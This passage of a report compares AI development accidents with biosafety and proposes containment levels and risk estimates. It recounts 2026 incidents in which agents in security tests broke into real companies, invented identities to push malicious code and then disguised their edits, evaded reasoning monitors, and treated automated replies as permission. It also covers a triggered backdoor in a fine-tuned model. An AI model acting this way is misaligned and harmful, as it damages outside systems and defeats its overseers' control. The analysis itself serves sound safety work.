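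By contrast, the case in the last row could be mistaken for harmless because nothing left the company. But if falsified records lead a company to release an unsafe model, that model's future users are exposed. When investigators ask who was exposed, they should therefore also ask who relies on the code, records or training data that the agent touched. Answering this will often take longer than the rest of the investigation, and investigators may not know the answer when they write their first report.

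None of the five cases is misuse or theft. That would change if a person turned out to have deliberately steered the agents, for example by planting an instruction for them to find. An investigator should check for this early, because an agent following a hidden instruction looks very much, from the outside, like one that has gone wrong by itself.

### The same act after public release

If OpenAI had released the agent in the Medicare case, and it had broken into the same website in the same way while researching medical spending for a customer, the breach would still be an accident because nobody intended it. It would be less clear whether it was an accident of development.

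The Cutter Laboratories case suggests that harm can count as a developer's accident even when it happens elsewhere. The fault in the polio vaccine was the company's, although the injuries happened in doctors' surgeries. Likewise, if an agent's habit of getting around refusals comes from its training, the fault was in the product when the developer released it.

However, a customer has more influence over an agent than a doctor has over a vaccine, because the customer chooses the task and the accounts and systems the agent can use. The developer's safeguards also differ between internal use and released products. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce this more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer for released products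 would have flagged many of the July actions. These are the company's own figures, and it obtained them when it already knew what to look for. Still, they suggest that the same model can be much more dangerous in some settings than in others.

It makes more sense to classify an event by who was running the model, and for what purpose, than by whether the model has been released. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product, but the copies that joined the attack on Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI with their filters off. If the developer or its contractors were running the model for their own work, the event is an accident of development, even if anyone can buy the same model. If a customer was running it, the event is an accident of use, and the report should name the model's training as a cause if the evidence supports that.

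This rule gives the main responsibility for investigating to whoever has the logs and could have stopped the agent, but the developer still can't ignore what happens to customers. If many customers report the same kind of break-in, the fault was probably already there at release. The developer should then record the release as a development accident, as a vaccine maker would for a bad batch, and list the customers' cases as its consequences.

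## Experiments and tests that create the danger

Some AI experiments are hazardous by design. A company may switch off a model's safeguards to test how well the model can attack computers. Researchers may train a model to behave badly so they can study the behaviour. A company may train a model in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into software, because the skill is useful. Nobody doing this work wants to hurt outsiders, so harm to them would be an accident. But the staff know about the hazard before they start and can plan for it.

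### Tests with the safeguards off

A released model has safety training, automatic filters called classifiers, and monitoring to prevent dangerous use. Testers remove some or all of these protections. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong at Anthropic in 2026, the models had no classifiers or monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks safety training.

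A developer may test a model with its refusals removed to learn what it could do for someone who got round its protections or stole its weights. If a model refuses to attack a practice target, its developer learns little about whether the model could have succeeded. The results help the developer decide what safeguards a release needs.

An agent could attack a real system with nothing in place to block it. This would put at risk the owners and users of any computer that the test machine can reach.

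Access to an unprotected model is also worth stealing. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run models at METR's expense. METR (2026) reports that the key worked only for public models and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been more serious if the key had worked for a model with its filters off.

### Models trained to misbehave

AI researchers sometimes give a model a fault to study the fault, much as medical researchers sometimes give an animal a disease. Anthropic did this in its experiment with cheating. Betley, Tan and colleagues did it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where a much narrower fault produced a surprisingly broad result.

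Researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model about topics unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers hand-picked, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

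The researchers trained several other models for comparison:

- A model trained on secure code showed no such effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it.
- Another model learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, say for a class on computer security. It did not become misaligned either. What the flawed code implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered more than the code itself.
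- A model trained to comply with harmful requests complied far more often than the insecure-code model did, but it was much less likely to express ill will when nobody had asked for anything harmful.
- One model learned to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would have passed it as safe.

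The experiment suggests that a company could train a model for one narrow job and accidentally change its behaviour everywhere else without noticing. Betley and colleagues say that training a model to attack systems for security testing might do this.

This experiment put very few people at risk, since the model could only answer questions. The same training would be much more dangerous in a capable agent with access to a company's code. Someone might mistake the faulty version for the normal one, or let its output into a later model's training data. Sensible precautions would be to use the weakest model that shows the effect, give it no tools, label and store it separately, and delete it afterward. These precautions would not stop a stranger from reading the paper and repeating the method on purpose, which is a matter for dual-use oversight.

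### Training for a dangerous skill

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that finds flaws in its customers' software. It builds practice targets and rewards the model during training whenever an attack works. Defenders have good reasons to want such a model. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that Hugging Face needed AI tools of its own to reconstruct the July attack. It also quotes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, who says attackers now come "at machine-speed".

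The company learns something about how far its methods can push the skill, but the run's main product is the skill itself. Betley and colleagues could have deleted their models once they had their results, but a company that has paid for a long training run will keep the model, copy it and sell access to it.

During training, the agents repeatedly practise attacks with real tools, so they are likely to find any route to outside systems that staff have left open, and the reward may reinforce using it. At this stage, the risk is to people whose systems the training machines can reach. After training, many more people are exposed, because the skill is in the weights and the classifiers are separate programs. A thief who took the weights would get the skill without the protection.

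It isn't always clear which training runs belong in this category. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws in other people's code, even if the developer didn't intend to build a model that could attack software. The developer may not know how much skill a run has produced until it tests the result. In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model had crossed the critical cybersecurity threshold in its own framework. A safety rule that applied only when a company declared a hazardous aim would miss models that gained the skill unintentionally.

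### The misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Irregular is an Israeli firm that tests several frontier AI companies' models before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a machine at a made-up company and retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were in fact online. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model:

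- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its made-up target in four runs and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought the year 2026 on the systems' calendars must be staged.
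- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company had overlooked a set of test sessions in its first review.

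Anthropic calls the July cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which might mean that newer models respond better, but it accepts that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence. It also says the research model went further before stopping than it should have.

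Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a security flaw in another organisation's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and how the company authorises reduced safety guardrails during tests. A biosafety officer would ask about authorisation first, because somebody should have to approve removing a safeguard and confirm that another barrier is working.

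OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular. According to Willison (2026), the company explained in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that a made-up target shared its name with a real domain, and that its model broke into the real website.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had guessed credentials and used public information to enter websites it believed were part of the test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that it did no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026),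 Google did not think it needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended.

That is a generous view of the safety checks. The model's own restraint was the check that worked, but only after the model had broken in. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026), Google learned of the case from Irregular in late July, so its own monitoring had apparently missed three break-ins for about two months.

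Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to controls on internet access and describes one test in detail. The agent had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get access to sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that its made-up names don't belong to anyone, but it overlooked a little-known website. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The break-ins were rare and usually came after hundreds of steps.

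Irregular also explains why monitoring did not help much. Most monitoring tools look for signs of an attack, but in these tests the agent is told to attack, so the tools constantly raise alarms. Developers therefore can't rely on monitoring alone in the tests where they have removed the most safeguards. Checking beforehand that the machine cannot reach the internet is simpler and more dependable.

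### Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had an incident during tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. The internet access was meant to let agents download tools and to make the test resemble what a capable human attacker could do.

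Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

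One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped every run within an hour. Some actions had a limited effect in the outside world, but AISI has found no resulting harm there. The attempt on the software project was a near miss, and AISI acknowledges that the outcome depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

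In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This was only part of the cause, because agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. Biosafety guidance recommends that laboratories review their risk assessments regularly for much the same reason.

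AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

Such incidents may not happen everywhere. METR says an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But Anthropic's first review missed a case, so METR's result is provisional.

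### Whether these were escapes

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models "broke out" of their test environment. Irregular's spokesperson rejects that kind of description in The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, saying the cases involved neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated attack. The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny* goes further, arguing that one contractor made the same error repeatedly, that Anthropic's model did exactly what the exercise told it to do, and that a contractor's mistake is entirely different from an AI deciding to break free.

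The critics are right to object to the word "escape". In Irregular's tests, the agents used a connection that people had left open, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to defeat a barrier. Anthropic also found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". This is a better description than rebellion, because a genie grants the wish but in a way that the person who made it would never have accepted.

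The claim that the models did exactly what they were told is harder to defend. Irregular says its instructions gave the simulated target's addresses inside its own network, and that a few models went after the real domain without being told to. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic says Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish its package that a human participant would probably have realised the exercise was no longer a simulation. As The Record observes, this is hard to reconcile with Irregular's denial of any sophisticated action.

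The accounts also differ on how much the cases had in common. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three, only one of which involved a company's name. The common fault was therefore probably the open connection, and fixing the names would not have been enough. Outsiders can't easily settle this. A critic quoted in a later article by The Record complained that nothing in Irregular's account "is falsifiable by an outside reader".

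A commenter on The Dossier's article pointed out that a faulty cage explains how the model got out but explains less about what it did next. Biosafety officers plan for both the escape and what follows. They assume that someone will eventually leave a barrier open, and they choose precautions according to what the organism would do then. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a release even though workers had removed the filter. An open connection is just as dangerous as a missing filter when the AI agent using it will scan thousands of strangers' machines to finish a task.

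An event can also be an accident when a contractor's mistake caused it. Procedural errors are the main recorded cause of laboratory infections, and those infections still count as accidents. By the test used here, the break-ins at the companies were accidents because nobody intended the harm and nobody took the weights. It is less obvious whether the models exceeded their permissions, since Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. But Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, and a sensible tester would have understood that real companies were off limits. The developers were using Irregular to do their own safety work, so these were development accidents even though a contractor ran the tests.

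How a company settles this dispute affects what it fixes. A company that blames only the contractor's error will close the connection and carry on. That would prevent many repeats, but AISI's agents caused trouble through a connection that was supposed to be there. A company that blames only the model may keep testing with an open connection and hope that the next model has better judgement. AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

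### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Biologists have argued for years about experiments that create the danger they study. In 2011 two research teams caused an outcry by altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) defends research on dangerous natural viruses, such as Ebola, because they already kill people and doctors need to understand them. He opposes enhancing viruses because this produces new ones of unknown potential, some of which could be terrible.

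Tests with the safeguards off are more like research on Ebola. The tester doesn't make the model more capable, but does remove some of the restraints on its abilities. Betley and colleagues did create a new harmful trait, but in a model that could do little with it, much as a virologist might work with a weakened strain. Training a model in a dangerous skill most closely resembles gain-of-function research, because the hazard is new and the model may be among the most powerful in the world.

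Results are hard to predict in both biology and AI development. Wain-Hobson (2026) discusses an experiment in which scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They built 285 of the designs and only 16 worked, which he takes as a sign that an organism's traits are hard to read from its genes (*Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*). AI developers have the same difficulty predicting a model's traits from its training plan, so a review before training should allow for a stronger result than anyone intends.

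The comparison fails in several ways. Growing a virus takes living cells, equipment and time, while a computer can copy a model exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. IBTimes UK draws a similar contrast between a pathogen, which needs a host, and an agent, which needs only "an open connection". But a developer can stop its agents as long as they run on its own machines, an advantage that disappears if someone copies the weights. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, whereas nobody could have recovered the anthrax released at Sverdlovsk.

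A more important difference is that companies want to sell the dangerous skill. There is no market for a more contagious flu, so the argument over gain-of-function research is mostly about whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Wain-Hobson challenges his opponents to name one case in which dangerous enhancement helped anyone develop a test, drug or vaccine. A company whose model finds software flaws could answer a similar challenge by listing the flaws it had found and fixed. The case for doing the work is therefore stronger in AI, but companies are also more tempted to do it carelessly because they want to sell the skill.

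A virologist can avoid creating an enhanced virus by not doing the experiment, but an AI developer may end up with a model that can attack computers even if it never trained the model to do so. Banning tests for this ability would then be a mistake, because the developer would still have the dangerous model and would know less about it.

AI tests also run at a scale that has no real equivalent in virology. Thousands of simulations in two or three days give a rare failure many chances to happen, and staff can't read every log.

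### Rasmussen's criticism

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satirical essay published in October, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) criticizes how AI companies handle the year's AI incidents by retelling them as if virology laboratories had caused them. Novel viruses leak into a competitor's laboratory and then abroad. The laboratories admit the leaks late and boast about how dangerous their next virus will be. An imaginary member of the public asks for an investigation, then for stricter regulation, and is finally told that people might start insisting the laboratories should not regulate themselves. Rasmussen writes that virologists already work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

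Her criticism is fair on the question of permission. No law required Anthropic, Meta or Google to get outside approval before testing a model with its safeguards off. The reporting duties in California and the EU begin only after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic has invited outside scrutiny but set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. METR also has an initial eight-week agreement that covers the break-ins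 and includes access to transcripts and staff. This is much better than relying on the company's word, but METR still has no power to forbid a test.

Rasmussen is less convincing when she says that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Wain-Hobson replies, in effect, that institutional review boards did not stop several American laboratories from adapting bird flu to humans. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, argues that pathogen research lacks a binding standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" or the agencies that fund it. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article on the campaigning news site The Defender, relays her essay.

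Chan worries particularly about privately funded research, which rules limited to publicly funded virology don't cover. This gap would matter even more in AI, because private companies fund most frontier development. A government that copied those rules for AI would leave out nearly all the experiments Rasmussen complains about.

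## How to grade accident risk before work begins

A biosafety committee sets a laboratory's biosafety level before work begins, based on the organism and the procedure. An AI developer can grade accident risk in much the same way, based on the model and the task it will do. The incidents of 2026 provide some numbers for this, but these are easy to misread.

### Four inputs

An assessor needs to know four things about the planned work:

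- what the system can do;
- how often it exceeds its permissions;
- what it can reach;
- how many copies will run, and for how long.

A system's capabilities determine which barriers will hold it. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A barrier that holds Sol may therefore not hold Astra. The models had their safeguards off and faced no human defenders, so the result does not prove that they could beat a well-guarded company's defences.

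How often a system exceeds its permissions depends partly on its instructions. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A developer should therefore measure this rate with the instructions it will use.

Reach means the networks, accounts, files and people that an agent can affect. The assessor should check it directly, because the plan may be wrong. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. Other developers probably make this mistake too, since specialists made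 it while building a test of network security.

Risk depends on how long each copy runs as well as on the number of copies, but people often forget about time. Developers usually quote rates per run, and runs differ greatly in length. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of breaking its limits in any given hour, its chance over a 20-hour run would be about 18 per cent, so a rate measured in one-hour tests would greatly understate the risk of the longer run.

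### A simple estimate

These inputs feed into a rough calculation:

expected events = runs × chance of a harmful unauthorised action per run × chance that it is not stopped

If an agent attempts something harmful in 2 per cent of 1,000 planned runs, and the safeguards miss 5 per cent of those attempts, the developer should expect 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 harmful attempt to get through. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one getting through is about 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent.

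A team that moves from 1,000 runs to 10,000 should expect ten events instead of one, even though the model is no worse. To get back to one, the team has to make the agent ten times less likely to attempt the action or the safeguards ten times less likely to miss it. The estimate covers only the number of events, so the assessor must judge separately how bad an event could be.

### Two rates from 2026

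A believable rate to put into the formula is hard to find. In its July tests, AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were alike and independent, true rates from roughly 4 to 15 per cent would fit that result reasonably well (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of a total of 43 that it made (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models for none out of 44. The overall figure of 8 per cent therefore depends heavily on how often AISI happened to run each model.

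Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, each a complete attempt at a task. That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. The three incidents took place in six runs, so about 4 in 100,000 runs were involved in an incident.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. It found no further cases as serious as those four. The seven runs now involved come to about 1.5 per 100 million transcripts, though a different choice of denominator would change only that rate, not what the model did.

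AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's original one, and almost none of that gap can be read as a difference in safety:

- AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed ones. Anthropic counted successful break-ins.
- AISI had opened the internet to its agents on purpose. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations have no connection, so an agent that tried to reach an outsider would usually have got nowhere.
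- AISI used a single hard challenge, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible. Anthropic's review covered many kinds of task.
- Anthropic's runs also differed in model, configuration and date. For that reason BTW Media calls the 141,006 the scope of a review and warns against treating it as the basis of a failure rate.

In the formula, AISI's 8 per cent is close to the chance that an agent attempts an action that safeguards would have to stop, while Anthropic's figure already accounts for the chance that the action is stopped. For a job of 10,000 runs, the first gives about 820 runs with such actions, and the second gives 0.2 break-ins. Because a developer in a hurry could choose whichever rate suited it, it should use the one from the setting most like the planned work, or the higher rate if no setting is close.

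### What a clean record can prove

Often the developer has seen no harmful actions at all. If the true chance per run is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask which values of p would make such a clean record unlikely, with a chance below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs are all clean, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. AISI's 44 clean runs with its other five models are consistent with a true rate of almost 7 per cent, which is close to the average for all seven models.

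A clean record also has to be long compared with the job ahead. If a developer sees no events in n tests and then plans N runs, the tests can only rule out a total above about 3N/n harmful attempts. Lowering that limit to one-tenth of an attempt for a job of 1,000 runs would require 30,000 clean tests. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those tests would cost about $5 million.

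Testing of this kind can support only modest claims about a model's behaviour, so containment has to address the risks that testing can't rule out. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the estimate fails

The arithmetic assumes that each run is a separate trial. Imagine 1,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking an outsider. If they act independently, about ten will attack, and a quick test would probably reveal the problem. If they copy one another, the whole group is statistically a single trial, with perhaps a 99 per cent chance that none attacks and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of attackers is still ten, but most tests would find nothing.

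This is a practical concern because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's runs were not independent either, so the interval of 4 to 15 per cent is too narrow. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, as OpenAI explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

The formula also treats the agent's attempt and the safeguard's failure as unrelated. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the same reasoning that let the model carry on led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI similarly found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors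 when told to try. A safeguard's average miss rate may therefore greatly understate how often it misses the attempts that matter most.

A model may also behave differently in a test. In September AISI published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off, run inside a simulation so that no attack could reach a real system. Astra created fake identities, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

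When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. However, the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

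A model's statements about its situation may not predict how it will act. When Anthropic edited the original Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

OpenAI's own tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 of the more serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included reading internal messages with a credential the model had extracted, and altering a script to get round a safeguard. Both rankings could be right, because these look like problems in everyday office and engineering work, whereas AISI had set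 up a security test. An assessor should give more weight to AISI's figures when planning a cybersecurity test and to OpenAI's when planning internal programming work, while remembering that OpenAI was testing its own product.

### Four illustrative levels

The estimate is so uncertain that it works better as a check on a plan than as the only basis for assigning a level. The levels below are illustrative, and no company or regulator uses them. They cover training, testing and internal use. A job belongs in the highest level whose entry condition it meets, and each level includes the precautions of the level below it.

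| Level | Entry condition | Precautions | Stop condition | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The system can act only on a disposable machine, and a mistake would cost little but time | Written permissions, ordinary logs and a named person in charge | Any action outside the permissions | The person in charge understands the cause and has fixed it |
| A2 | An agent works unattended on systems that matter to the company, but could not defeat ordinary isolation, and staff could undo any damage | The least access that the task needs, a short list of allowed connections, logs the agent can't alter, and a check that each task has a permitted solution | Any attempt to cross the boundary, or a gap in the logs | Someone outside the project confirms the repair |
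| A3 | The agent might defeat ordinary isolation, or its safeguards are off, or it could harm outsiders | No live internet, copies kept apart, monitoring that can halt the work, and a serious attempt to break the containment beforehand | Any crossing, any contact between separated copies, or loss of monitoring; the halt is automatic | The company's safety body approves, after outside assessors have tested the repaired containment |
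| A4 | A failure could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, or nobody can show that containment would hold | A written safety argument that outsiders have reviewed, and the smallest scale that will do the job | Any evidence against an assumption in that argument | An outside body with power to refuse approves a revised argument |

The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would fall under A3 despite its harmless task, because it could reach outsiders' systems.

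The ban on live internet at A3 makes security tests less realistic. AISI is building finer network controls to keep some of that realism. A developer could allow exceptions at A3, provided someone other than the test's designer approves them and the connection reaches only named sites.

The estimate then shows whether the precautions are strong enough for the size of the job. If a company plans 2,000 runs of a security test and assumes the 21 per cent rate that AISI saw with Mythos 5, it should expect harmful attempts in 420 runs. To keep the expected number of events below one-tenth, its safeguards can fail no more than once in 4,200 attempts. To demonstrate this by the 3/n rule, the company would need to test the safeguards against about 12,600 attempts without a failure.

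Few companies will have such evidence. Companies without it can reduce the number of runs, remove the impossible tasks that make agents more likely to break rules, or add a second barrier. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000 only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A second barrier gives no extra protection against a stolen password that opens both.

### Safety cases before training continues

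OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed a different way to decide whether work should go ahead. It called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to model development, including training, as well as deployment.

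OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers:

- clean faulty tasks out of the training data and avoid rewarding cheating;
- keep the model's reasoning hidden from automatic graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it;
- track how often models recognise a test, and set a level at which this blocks further work;
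- use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service it could touch;
- store records where nobody can rewrite them;
- alert someone on call and automatically pause a run when monitoring finds serious misbehaviour.

Most of these would fit in the precautions for A3. OpenAI's proposal is more detailed than a set of levels can be, because the developer has to make an argument about a particular run. It is also narrower, since the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

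Levels and safety cases can work together, much as a biosafety level sets a laboratory's default precautions and a risk assessment adjusts them. Without levels, each developer decides for itself how much evidence is enough. A level without a safety case may leave a false assumption undiscovered, and a safety case can too, as OpenAI's did in September when it assumed that a model could not reach the live internet. The stop condition at A4 therefore refers to assumptions, and the developer should list them in advance and check each one while the work is running.

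In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for containment that rises with capability. The levels follow that principle but give capability less weight on its own. A very capable model that answers written questions on an isolated machine may pose less accident risk than a weaker agent with passwords to a hospital's computers. OpenAI came closer to this view when it concluded that Astra had crossed its critical cybersecurity threshold. It wanted safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users, both during development and before deployment.

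### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused and restarted work. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its records, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. This was a good stop condition because Anthropic acted on a possible breach without waiting to confirm it. It has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

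In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine, work on Astra would stay paused until OpenAI had moved it fully to the new security standard.

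OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the breach to 2 September, though earlier press reports gave 20 September. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with added safeguards. It announced this on 23 October, one day after METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what the company's red-teaming agents (models set to attack its defences) found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

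Red-teaming is meant to find such flaws, and a company that looks hard will always find some. But an outsider can't tell from the dates which flaws OpenAI had fixed before it restarted. A restart notice should list the known flaws, state which ones the company has fixed, and explain why it accepts the others.

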